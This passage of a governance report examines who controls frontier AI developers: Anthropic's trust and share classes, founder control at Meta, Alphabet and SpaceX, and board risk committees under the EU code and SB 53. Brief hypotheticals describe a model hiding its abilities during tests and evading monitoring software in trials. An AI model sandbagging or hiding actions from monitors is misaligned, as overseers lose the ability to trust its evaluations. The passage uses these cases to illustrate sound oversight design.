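- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who still chairs the trust;
- Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND;
- Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action;
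- Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US;
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, who has since left and now sits on the board of OpenAI's charity.

Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined later. He won the 2022 Nobel Prize in economics for work on banks' role in financial crises. In Anthropic's announcement of the appointment, its president, Daniela Amodei, said that AI may affect the economy more than any other technology in modern history and that the company has a duty to understand those effects.

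Anthropic's board now has seven seats. Daniela Amodei chairs it, and her brother Dario, the chief executive, is a member. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings is the lead independent director. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee.

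Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026 gave the trust's appointees a majority of Anthropic's board. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics who has followed the trust, puts the deadline for that majority at September 2027, so Anthropic met it about 17 months early.

The board's growth from five seats to seven could have weakened the trust, because three directors are a majority of five but not of seven. Anthropic states in its share-offering prospectus that the directors elected by Class T stock will be a majority of the authorised seats. If that wording holds, the company cannot outnumber them by adding seats.

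### The five classes of shares

The October 2026 prospectus describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes the "Class T directors" | No |
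| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by the co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Class N shares keep some of Anthropic's richest investors from voting in its elections. Google and Amazon each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, which would make them powerful voters if their shares carried ordinary votes. When a holder sells a Class N share to an unaffiliated buyer, it generally becomes a Class A share, which carries a vote.

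According to Zvi Mowshowitz's analysis of the prospectus in the newsletter thezvi, employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. Those who have pledged more therefore have a larger say in the few matters on which Class E votes.

Anthropic added Class F, a special share for its founders, late in drafting its prospectus. The first of seven drafts had no such share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). In that draft, the trust held control. The new share changed how far the trustees can act without the founders' agreement.

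### How four founders can fill three seats

The general vote covers matters that go to shareholders as a whole, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Class F always carries 50.1% of it, however many other shares exist. If all the other voting shares together have *V* votes, then

Class F votes = *V* × 50.1 ÷ 49.9, or about 1.004 *V*.

If Anthropic had 10 billion Class A shares, the single Class F share would have about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic then issued another 10 billion Class A shares, the Class F share would have about 20.08 billion votes. Issuing new shares would therefore dilute the founders' wealth but not their control.

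Founder LLC has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides. Any four can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The seven together own about 10% of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists almost equal holdings for them, between 241 million and 245 million shares each. So four founders who own less than 6% of the company could fill three seats on its board even if every other voter opposed them.

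Dario Amodei has one of the seven votes in Founder LLC, so he needs three other votes to use the share. Each founder can also vote their own Class A shares independently. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, says some of Founder LLC's decisions need more than a simple majority.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split evenly over a candidate who has 60% of the Class A votes. Class F would then also vote 60% for the candidate, and the outside shareholders would in effect decide the election.

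### The seventh seat

The trust can choose only three of Anthropic's seven directors on its own, though it is often described as electing four. Boston 25 News reports that the general vote fills another three seats and that the seventh has a special rule. The trust nominates this director but cannot appoint or remove them without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

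The rule matters most if the trustees lose confidence in the chief executive. Dismissal takes four votes on a full board, and the trustees can keep replacing their own three directors until all three favour it. If the three directors elected by the general vote support the chief executive, the seventh director decides. In the invented company Alder, the trust could replace a fourth director who disagreed with it, but Anthropic's trustees would first need permission from a committee that includes the chief executive's sister.

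That committee limits the trust's power, and Daniela Amodei, a founder, can sit on it because of an exemption in Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts companies that are controlled by someone. Anthropic counts as controlled because of the trust's power over its board, The Standard reports.

The founders cannot easily remove the seventh director either, since the seat belongs to the trust's class. A director whom both sides accept could therefore oppose either of them without much risk of being removed, which is useful for someone who may have to break a tie. But such a director is hard to find, because the founders have most reason to reject a candidate who might stand up to them, even if the trustees like the candidate for that reason.

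If the two sides never agreed, the seventh seat could stay empty, leaving the board split three to three. Because a tied motion fails, the directors elected by the general vote could then block the dismissal of a chief executive, but they could not pass anything without support from one of the trust's directors. The vacancy would therefore favour whoever was already running the company.

Vacancies in the other three trust seats would do more damage. If two of the trust's four seats were empty, the other directors would outnumber its appointees three to two. The trustees can prevent this because they need nobody's consent to fill their first three seats. They reached a majority well before the deadline, which suggests that delay is not a serious problem now, but it could become one if the trustees were divided.

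Gadinis concludes that the trust can hold Anthropic to its mission only up to a point, because the trustees do not make everyday decisions and "may not be able to remove a majority" of the directors. The published description of the 2023 plan included no such limit. The trust has since formally gained a seat, but it needs the founders' cooperation to use it.

### What happens when the founders leave

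Class F has no fixed end date. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, it ends if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, so five would have to leave. A 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. The whole process takes about a year and a half from the day the fifth founder leaves. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

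Founders may also have to keep some of their shares to count towards the three. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reported in September that at least three of them would have to hold a minimum number of shares. Libnanews likewise refers to three "eligible" founders.

After Class F ends, Class A shareholders will elect the directors whom the founders used to choose, and the trust will keep its own seats. The board will also become staggered. A hostile investor would then need at least two elections to replace all the directors chosen by the general vote, if their terms ended in different years. But staggering could hamper the trustees too. Under Delaware's default rule on removal, they could no longer replace their directors at will unless Anthropic's charter made an exception.

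Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, because no one else would have comparable power over the board. He expects this to happen well after the period when Anthropic anticipates the most dramatic advances in AI. If he is right, the trustees will have the least freedom in the years Anthropic designed the trust for.

### Who can override the trust

The designers always meant there to be a way around the trustees. Morley and colleagues describe three ways of changing the trust or its powers under the original arrangement:

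1. The trustees and the shareholders could agree to a change.
2. The trustees and the company's directors could agree to one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
3. A large enough majority of shareholders could act without the trustees.

Anthropic called the last of these a failsafe. It argued that nobody gets a structure like this right at the first attempt, so investors needed protection if the trustees used their powers badly. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats, because by then the company would have more experience with the design and the stakes would be higher.

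Neither account gave the size of that majority. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later quoted a figure from the charter Anthropic had before it went public. Shareholders could meet the threshold with 85% of the general voting power, not counting Class T, or by meeting several separate thresholds, including 75% of the voting preferred shares outside the earliest series. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares. According to the article, at least 75% of the board also had to support any change to the charter's terms on the trust. On a five-member board that meant four directors, so once the trust had elected three, they could have blocked any such change.

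These figures may no longer apply. None of the five share classes in the new prospectus is preferred stock, so the second set of thresholds cannot work as it did. Class F also changes the effect of the first set. If the 85% rule survived the listing and Class F counts towards it, the founders have 50.1% of the votes and need another 34.9%, or about 70% of the remaining votes. Outside shareholders with just over 30% of those remaining votes could therefore keep the trust in place.

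Mowshowitz instead reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That would explain why Anthropic created a class of shares that lets employees vote on a few special matters and then disappears along with the founders' share. Libnanews reports that changes to Class T have conditions separate from the ordinary vote. This implies that the founders' 50.1% is not enough by itself, which fits Mowshowitz's reading but would also fit an 85% rule.

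Under an 85% rule, the founders would have to persuade many shareholders who do not work for the company, whereas on Mowshowitz's reading the staff's support would be enough. Employees with large charitable pledges might well defend the trust, and they would have the most votes in Class E. But they also depend on the founders for their jobs, and in a dispute serious enough to threaten the trust, many of them would probably already support management. OpenAI's employees helped bring Altman back in 2023 after the board fired him.

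Mowshowitz's reading is only one analyst's interpretation, but it is the better guide to the current structure because it rests on the prospectus for the listing, while the 85% figure comes from a charter written for a private company. The exact threshold matters less for outside investors, who could not reach 85% without the founders if Class F counts towards the total. The trust is therefore much better protected against outside investors than against the founders.

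The Standard reports that if the trust's Class T stock disappeared, or passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. But they would no longer answer to anyone chosen for independence from the company's profits.

### Trustees who choose their own successors

A body that picks its own members can drift from its purpose with no outsider able to correct it. Morley and colleagues compare the LTBT to a nonprofit hospital in this respect. They argue that one-year terms make the trustees regularly reassess one another, and that the duty to consult the company keeps them in touch with the business.

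Annual terms make trustees depend on one another for reappointment. Five trustees who get on well can reappoint one another indefinitely, and one who annoys the rest can lose the position within a year. A trustee who wants to challenge the company must therefore keep the support of colleagues who may prefer to avoid conflict. Longer terms, perhaps a single term of six years, would make each trustee more secure but make a poor choice harder to undo.

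Letting the trustees choose their successors is easiest to defend as the least bad way to keep them independent, provided that outsiders can see what they do. If shareholders elected the trustees, the trust would come to represent the investors it is supposed to balance. If the company chose them, they would owe their positions to the people they oversee, as the first five did. A government or a university could make some of the appointments, but it would bring its own interests.

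### Expertise in AI safety

Mowshowitz calls the LTBT "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Of the first five trustees, only Christiano was known for technical AI safety research. Bernanke is an economist, and Shah has a background in global health.

The best reply is that trustees need to judge people more than AI models, because they choose the directors who oversee managers and researchers. Bernanke's field is also more relevant than it looks. In 2023 Anthropic gave the risk that banks create for the whole financial system as an example of a harm that falls on outsiders, and Bernanke has both studied that risk and dealt with it in office.

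Trustees cannot choose directors well unless they can tell whether the current ones are doing their job. Suppose Anthropic's researchers disagree about whether a new model is hiding its abilities during tests, and the board accepts the more reassuring view. A trustee would need to know whether the tests could have detected the problem. The directors on the safety and risk committee might not be able to explain this, because neither Narasimhan nor Liddell made his career in AI research. Narasimhan does know an industry in which companies must test dangerous products before selling them, which may be the best substitute for a background in AI research.

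OpenAI's charity has more technical expertise, with Christiano and Zico Kolter both on its safety committee. Anthropic's trustees could narrow the gap without changing the trust's structure. They have the right to request company resources, which they could use to hire outside specialists, and they could fill the next vacancy with a researcher.

### The trust agreement

When Anthropic announced the trust, it described the trust's governing agreement but did not publish the text. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that the charter settled some questions about the trust, but that crucial answers to others were still in the agreement. Both documents can limit the same power, so a trust that looked secure under the charter might be easy to change under the agreement.

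Anthropic had some excuse for caution in 2023, when it was a private company with an untested design that it said others should not yet copy. The excuse is weaker now that public investors own shares and the trust chooses directors for a company worth more than $1 trillion. The listing has already revealed much more about the share classes, and Gadinis expects it to reveal more because investors will ask questions and the company will want their confidence.

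But investors will mostly ask about whatever affects the share price, and some of the most important terms may not affect it. The public would want to know, for instance, how the trustees can remove a fellow trustee and on what grounds the company has refused the trustees information.

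## The case for control by founders

Anthropic's trustees share power over the board with the company's founders. At Meta and SpaceX one founder holds that power alone, and at Alphabet two founders hold it together. At these three companies, the founders kept shares with more votes than the ones the company sold to the public.

The argument for founder control, like the arguments for a charity or a trust, starts from the worry that shareholders will push a company to release models too early. A founder with most of the votes can refuse, and investors cannot replace them for it. The founder can also spend heavily on research that may take decades to pay off. When Google went public in 2004, Larry Page and Sergey Brin promised a structure "designed for stability over long time horizons", a line that the board still quotes in Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). The board adds that the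 structure "insulates us from short-term pressures", and cites the company's early work in AI as an example of what this made possible.

Founders' votes block takeovers too. Someone who bought every Class A share in Meta would have only 39% of the votes.

A founder may also act faster than a committee. Suppose engineers discover that a new model is helping criminals break into hospital computers. Any chief executive could withdraw the model, but one who depends on investors' support might hesitate, for fear of being fired over the lost sales if the alarm proves false. A founder who controls the company does not have that worry. It is also clear afterwards who made the decision, whereas the members of a committee can blame one another.

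Founders often started the company for a purpose, and may care about that purpose more than a hired manager would. In its share-listing documents, Anthropic describes its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", The Straits Times reports. The company also says there that it chose not to build image and video generators, which it considered commercially attractive, so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. The founders made that choice before they had their Class F share, but special votes may matter more once a company is listed and has to answer to investors who have never met its founders.

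### Ten votes a share

Alphabet and SpaceX have the same one-vote Class A and ten-vote Class B shares as Meta, and at all three companies founders and other insiders hold most of the Class B. Let *x* be the founder's fraction of all the company's shares. If the founder holds only Class B shares and everyone else holds Class A shares, the founder has a majority of the votes when

10*x* > 1 − *x*, which means *x* > 1/11, or about 9.1%.

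Non-voting shares further reduce the stake a founder needs for control. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* lists 5,438 million non-voting Class C shares, about 45% of all its stock. A founder there needs a majority of votes only among the remaining 55%, and one eleventh of that is 5% of all stock.

The table compares the founders' votes with their ownership, using share counts from Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), Alphabet's proxy statement and SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), a June version of its listing prospectus.

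| Founder | Share of votes | Share of all stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 60.8% | 13.5% |
| Larry Page (Alphabet) | 27.4% | At least 3%, counting only his voting shares |
| Sergey Brin (Alphabet) | 25.3% | About 6% |
| Elon Musk (SpaceX) | 82.4% | About 46% |

Brin's ownership includes about 360 million non-voting shares, which appear in Alphabet's *SEC Form 4* (2026).

**Meta** is the simplest case. Zuckerberg is founder, chairman and chief executive, and he owns 99.8% of the Class B shares. He could sell almost a third of them and keep a majority of the votes, if the shares he sold converted to ordinary ones.

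**Alphabet** fits the argument about one accountable person less well. Neither Page nor Brin has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide. Sundar Pichai now runs the company, and the founders supervise him as directors. Alphabet's non-voting shares help the founders keep control, because the company can pay employees in stock for years without diluting the founders' votes. NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan, a shareholder that campaigns for equal voting rights, says insiders used their ten-vote shares to approve the non-voting class over other shareholders' opposition.

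SpaceX, which owns xAI, gives its founder a second form of control. Its Class B shares elect a majority of the board as a separate class for as long as any of them exist, and Musk owns 91.6% of them. If the other holders kept their roughly 477 million Class B shares, Musk could sell all but slightly more than that number of his own, leaving him with less than 4% of the company, and still choose most of the directors. By comparison, Zuckerberg would lose his majority of the votes at Meta if his stake fell to about 9%.

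Musk can already vote 1.3 billion SpaceX shares that he has not yet earned, which carry about a fifth of all the company's votes. He will own one billion of them outright only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend on market value and on building data centres away from Earth that supply 100 terawatts of computing a year. Without these unearned shares, he would own about 40% of the company and have about 78% of the votes, so they add little to his control today, but they would protect it if SpaceX issued many more shares.

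### A founder who makes a serious mistake

A company's board can ordinarily dismiss a bad chief executive. At SpaceX, only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, according to Fortune (2026). CalPERS, California's public pension fund, and officials in New York objected to this before the listing, pointing out that "as a mathematical matter" Musk would have to vote against himself to be removed.

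Meta's board could in principle dismiss Zuckerberg, since all its other directors count as independent, but he could replace them at the next annual election. Alphabet's board cites its independent chair and committees as a check on management. Directors at both companies can ask hard questions and withhold approval, which may be enough when a founder is open to persuasion, but they can only delay a founder who is determined.

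Outside shareholders have opposed founder control. NorthStar has asked Meta and Alphabet to move to one vote per share, and calculates that 88% of outside shareholders at Meta and 98% at Alphabet supported the idea in 2025, but it failed at both companies. Meta's shareholders again rejected the outside proposals in May 2026 (Barchart, 2026), and Alphabet's did the same in June.

A founder's mistakes also cost other people money. In October 2025, Meta's market value fell by $214 billion after investors were alarmed by its spending on AI, according to NorthStar. Zuckerberg's 13.5% share of that loss was about $29 billion, and other shareholders bore the remaining $185 billion or so. This division of losses can favour safety, because a founder who delays a dangerous model also bears only a small part of the cost. But the founder decides how to spend investors' money, and Zuckerberg was spending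 it to build AI faster.

Founders are not always more cautious than their investors. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times reports that for years before that, the company had resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. Those shareholders wanted more protection for the public, and Zuckerberg had the votes to defeat them. The case for founder control depends on investors mostly pushing for less caution. They may still do so when a delay would cost billions, but Meta's record is a reason not to assume it.

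### Limits on lawsuits at SpaceX

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder may still be able to sue. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf for harming it. Zuckerberg and other Meta directors settled one such suit, over users' privacy, for $190 million in November 2025. NorthStar calls it the second-largest settlement of its kind.

SpaceX has made this remedy much harder to use, so the shareholders who have almost no say in choosing the directors also have little chance of taking them to court. Its bylaws restrict where and how shareholders may bring claims, and send some disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge. National Law Review (2026) reports that the arbitration rule covers claims under securities law, and that a derivative suit requires a stake worth tens of billions of dollars. SpaceX can set that requirement because it chose Texas law.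 Companies defend such limits as protection against lawyers who file weak cases in the hope of a settlement, but a much lower threshold would stop most of those cases.

### Heirs and buyers

Founders' shares usually lose their extra votes when they change hands, which should reassure people who trust a particular founder but may not trust whoever comes next. Alphabet's Class B shares become Class A shares when sold, and SpaceX's do the same on any transfer that its charter does not exempt. A rival company or a foreign investor therefore could not buy Musk's shares and get ten votes for each.

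The case for founder control does not extend to heirs, because it rests on the founder's own judgment and commitment. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares to members of Musk's family as well as to Musk, so control could pass to someone who has never worked on AI.

If Musk sold all his Class B shares in SpaceX to outsiders, the rule on transfers would convert them to Class A shares. The remaining Class B holders, who own less than 4% of the company on the June figures, would then elect most of the board.

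### A founder's aims may change

Founders can keep voting control of a company even as it loses its original purpose. Google's founders were known for the motto "Don't be evil" when they took the company public. Seven years later, the US Federal Trade Commission charged Google with deceiving users about their privacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. A second privacy case led to a $22.5 million penalty. Google settled both without admitting wrongdoing. The founders' 2004 letter to investors said Google's executives and directors would together have 61.4% of the votes after the listing, so outside shareholders could not simply have outvoted them to put business first.

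Musk's pay shows how a founder can gain new reasons to move quickly. His 302 million shares tied to data centres in space were worth about $41 billion at SpaceX's listing price of $135. He gets all of them only if SpaceX's market value exceeds $6.5 trillion and the company builds an enormous amount of computing capacity. He is still rich enough to turn down profit, but a long pause in AI development would put a large reward at risk.

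One reply is that the alternatives to founder control also drift from the company's original mission. OpenAI's charity agreed to two restructurings under pressure from investors, and trustees who choose their own successors may gradually lose interest in the mission. A founder at least has a public reputation tied to the company's original promises. Critics can appeal to that reputation, but they can't enforce the promises.

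### Clauses that end special votes

Defenders of founder control can answer several of these objections by proposing a sunset clause, which turns the founder's shares into ordinary ones after a set time or event. SpaceX has no such clause, according to National Law Review. Anthropic's Class F share has one, which takes effect after most of the founders have gone.

The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large American investors, recommends a seven-year limit on extra votes. NorthStar has proposed that Meta and Alphabet phase them out over the same period, or another that the board can justify. A fixed date is simple and hard to evade, but it applies regardless of what the company is doing at the time. Google listed in 2004 and Facebook, now Meta, in 2012. A seven-year limit would have ended their founders' extra votes in 2011 and 2019, before either company had built anything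 like today's models. At SpaceX, the extra votes would last until 2033, so Musk would keep control through years in which AI may change more than it has so far.

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel propose letting shareholders who are independent of the founder vote on whether to extend the dual-class structure. This would work well for investors, who could let a founder keep control only while he or she made them money, but it would work badly for safety. A founder who had given up billions to avoid a disaster would have the weakest case for an extension, because shareholders would see the lost profits but not the disaster that was avoided.

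A clause that ends the founder's control on death, departure or incapacity fits the argument better, since the argument depends on the person. It also keeps control from passing to heirs. It does nothing about a founder who stays for decades and makes bad decisions, so a drafter might add a time limit long enough to cover the period of greatest risk, though nobody knows how long that period is.

### Do companies with unequal votes perform better?

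Meta's board says "various studies" have found that unequal voting rights do not hold back a company's performance, but it names none. Published research only partly supports the board's view.

In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick studied American companies that had two classes of shares between 1995 and 2002. They found that a company's market value, relative to its assets, was higher where insiders had a larger claim on profits and lower where they had more votes. Zuckerberg has many votes and a modest stake, the combination associated with lower value. Musk owns a much larger part of his company, so on this evidence his interests should be closer to those of other shareholders.

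*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), by Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie, found that as the gap between insiders' votes and their ownership widened, chief executives were paid more and companies more often made acquisitions that lost money for shareholders. Investment in buildings and equipment also added less to shareholders' wealth, which is relevant to founders who are now spending heavily on data centres.

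Like the research on Danish foundations, these studies measure commercial success, which is a poor guide to safety. If a founder refuses to sell a dangerous model, the company's value falls and the refusal looks like bad management. A study of safety would have to compare how often developers with and without controlling founders delayed a release or withdrew a product, but there are too few frontier developers for a reliable comparison.

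The benefit to investors also seems to fade as companies age. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), matched American companies that had listed with unequal votes since 1980 to similar companies with equal votes. The companies with unequal votes were valued more highly when they listed, but the advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported a similar result in a 2018 speech, *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*. His staff examined 157 companies that had listed with unequal votes. Seven or more years after listing, those whose founders could keep their special votes forever were worth noticeably less than those with a sunset clause.

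The companies in both comparisons chose their own voting rules, so some of the difference may come from the kind of founder who agrees to a time limit. Alphabet and Meta are also large exceptions to the average. Alphabet has been public for 22 years and Meta for 14, and both are among the most valuable companies in the world.

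## The case for an expert, independent board backed by law

A founder, a charity or trustees can choose a company's directors, but the directors still have to oversee the company. Supporters of an expert, independent board think this oversight matters more than who holds the special shares. They want directors who understand how an AI model can fail, hear about problems early and can stop a project. They also want the law to set minimum standards for every developer.

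In 2015, listeria in ice cream made by the American company Blue Bell killed three people. A shareholder sued the directors, and in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, and managers had received worrying reports that never reached the directors. A charity with a special share could have appointed different directors, but they would have known no more unless someone had sent them the test results.

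The court confirmed that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to their business. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so their boards already have this duty. The standard is low because shareholders have to show bad faith, and even a board with a poor reporting system can usually show that it tried. Supporters of this view therefore want more specific rules.

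Legislators could apply such rules to companies whose owners would never give up control. Congress is unlikely to take away Mark Zuckerberg's extra votes, but it could tell Meta how to oversee dangerous models. After the 2008 financial crisis, it required large listed banks to have a board risk committee with at least one expert in managing risk at large, complex firms. Federal Reserve rules also require an independent director to chair the committee and a chief risk officer to report to both the committee and the chief executive.

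### Who sits on the boards now

The table shows the voting directors of three boards in early December 2026. "Outside directors" are neither employees nor founders of the company. This is easier to check than independence, which each board judges for itself. Someone counts as an AI safety researcher if they have published research in the field.

| | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Group PBC | Anthropic |
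| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directors | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Outside directors | 10 (91%) | 8 (89%) | 5 (71%) |
| AI safety researchers | Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano | None | Dario Amodei, the chief executive |
| Outside directors with known commercial ties | At least four: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, David Vélez and Robin Vince | The same four | At least one: Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, which invested in Anthropic |
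| Safety committee | Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Relies on the Foundation's | Safety and risk committee |

Large developers have little trouble finding independent directors. Seven of Alphabet's ten directors count as independent, as does everyone on Meta's board except Zuckerberg. Directors who know AI safety are much rarer. None of the nine voting members of the board of OpenAI's company has published research on the subject, although Kolter and Christiano, who have, can attend as observers. At Anthropic, the only director who has published such research runs the company, so no outside director could check his technical judgment.

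Most of the outside directors have experience with other serious risks. Vas Narasimhan, who sits on Anthropic's safety and risk committee, has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, according to Anthropic. Chris Liddell, the committee's other member, was finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). Reed Hastings has served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025).

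OpenAI's Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, including a period as its chief risk officer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The SSC's members include D'Angelo, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Both also sit on the company's board, so they oversee decisions for which they share responsibility.

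Expertise and independence can be hard to find in the same person. The people who know most about frontier models have often worked for a developer, as Christiano did, while someone with no connection to the industry may need a year to learn how to read a safety test. A board can deal with this by appointing both kinds of people, as long as the experts have enough colleagues willing to back them.

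Alphabet and Meta handle AI through board committees with much wider duties. To settle a shareholder lawsuit in 2025, Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. Meta has had an audit and risk oversight committee for years. A committee that also monitors privacy cases, competition law and data breaches may have little time to review an unreleased model.

Outsiders can find out how many directors a company has, but they can rarely see what those directors do. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to make so little public.

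### How bad news reaches the directors

In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposes that AI developers manage risk the way banks and other large companies do. The teams that build and sell a model would be responsible for its risks. Specialists in risk and compliance would advise those teams and challenge their conclusions. Internal auditors would check whether both groups are doing their jobs and report to the board.

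Suppose that Alder, the invented company, adopts this system and is about to release a new model.

1. The engineers test the model and find that it hid its actions from monitoring software in three of 1,000 trials. They consider this acceptable.
2. Staff working for the chief risk officer, the executive responsible for risk, repeat the test with harder tasks. The model now hides its actions in 40 of 1,000 trials.
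3. The chief risk officer recommends a delay, and the chief executive disagrees. The chief risk officer takes the disagreement straight to the board's risk committee, without needing the chief executive's permission.
4. The committee questions both of them separately, pays an outside expert for advice, and halts the release.
5. Internal auditors find out why the engineers' test missed most of the problem, and tell the committee whether other models went through the same test.

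Each step depends on a rule written in advance. The committee can halt the release only if the board has given it that power. The chief risk officer can speak freely only if the chief executive cannot dismiss them or cut their pay without the committee's consent. The auditors need access to test records and enough technical knowledge to notice what is missing.

Employees also need a way to report problems that any of these people ignore. An engineer who thinks a manager has removed bad results from a report should be able to contact the committee or the auditors without the manager finding out. The company must protect the engineer from punishment, even if the concern turns out to be an honest mistake.

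In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argues that internal auditors could find weak safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger and act as a contact for whistleblowers. He also acknowledges that audits slow people down, that senior managers can gain influence over the auditors, and that an auditor who does not understand the work will miss its faults. The New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have an internal audit function. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, proposed such a rule in 2013 but withdrew it.

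Experts supported most of these measures before any law required them. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023) reports a survey in which Schuett and six colleagues asked 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with all 50, including a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team. Agreement was highest, at 98%, for five practices, including risk assessments before release and audits of models by outsiders. The survey is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers chose whom to ask, the replies came before today's models existed, and it is easier to endorse a practice in a questionnaire than to accept the delays it causes.

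Developers have since built parts of the system. Stokel-Walker reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI assesses each model and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a delegate decides. Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure it followed its own safety policy. In 2024 it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. He understood the models, but he had to check the safety of research he helped to lead. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for regular risk reports and for outside reviewers to examine them.

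### What the EU code and California's SB 53 require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes close to Schuett's design. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers models that could cause harm on a very large scale, and asks each signatory to assign four jobs:

- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
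- **Ownership** of the risk goes to the executives whose work creates it, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** go to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not run the activities that create the risk.
- **Assurance**, which means checking that the system works, goes to someone such as a head of internal audit.

Signatories also promise to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Signatories must not retaliate against employees who report concerns to the authorities, and should remind staff every year of the policy that protects them. An arrangement like Kaplan's, in which one person both leads research and monitors its safety, would be hard to reconcile with the third job.

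A company that refuses to sign can show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much less specific about who should do what. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning roughly those that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The plan must describe the internal governance practices that ensure people follow it. The law does not require a risk committee, a chief risk officer or internal auditors.

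SB 53 is stricter about reports from staff. Large developers must let employees who work on these risks report a serious danger anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on what it is doing about the report, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses a director or officer of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. At Blue Bell, a quarterly rule like this could have brought the contamination reports to the board within three months.

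The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who learns that a customer is misusing a model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Quarterly reports may also come too late, since a company can train and release a model between two of them. Employees therefore need a way to send urgent warnings directly to the committee's chair.

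California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own published plan. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models, which gives it far more force.

Neither SB 53 nor the European code requires a majority of independent directors, or even one director who understands AI. A developer could satisfy both with a risk committee made up of two loyal friends of the chief executive, if the EU accepted the committee as suitable. The two measures therefore do more to inform the board than to determine how it uses the information.

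### Evaluators inside the companies

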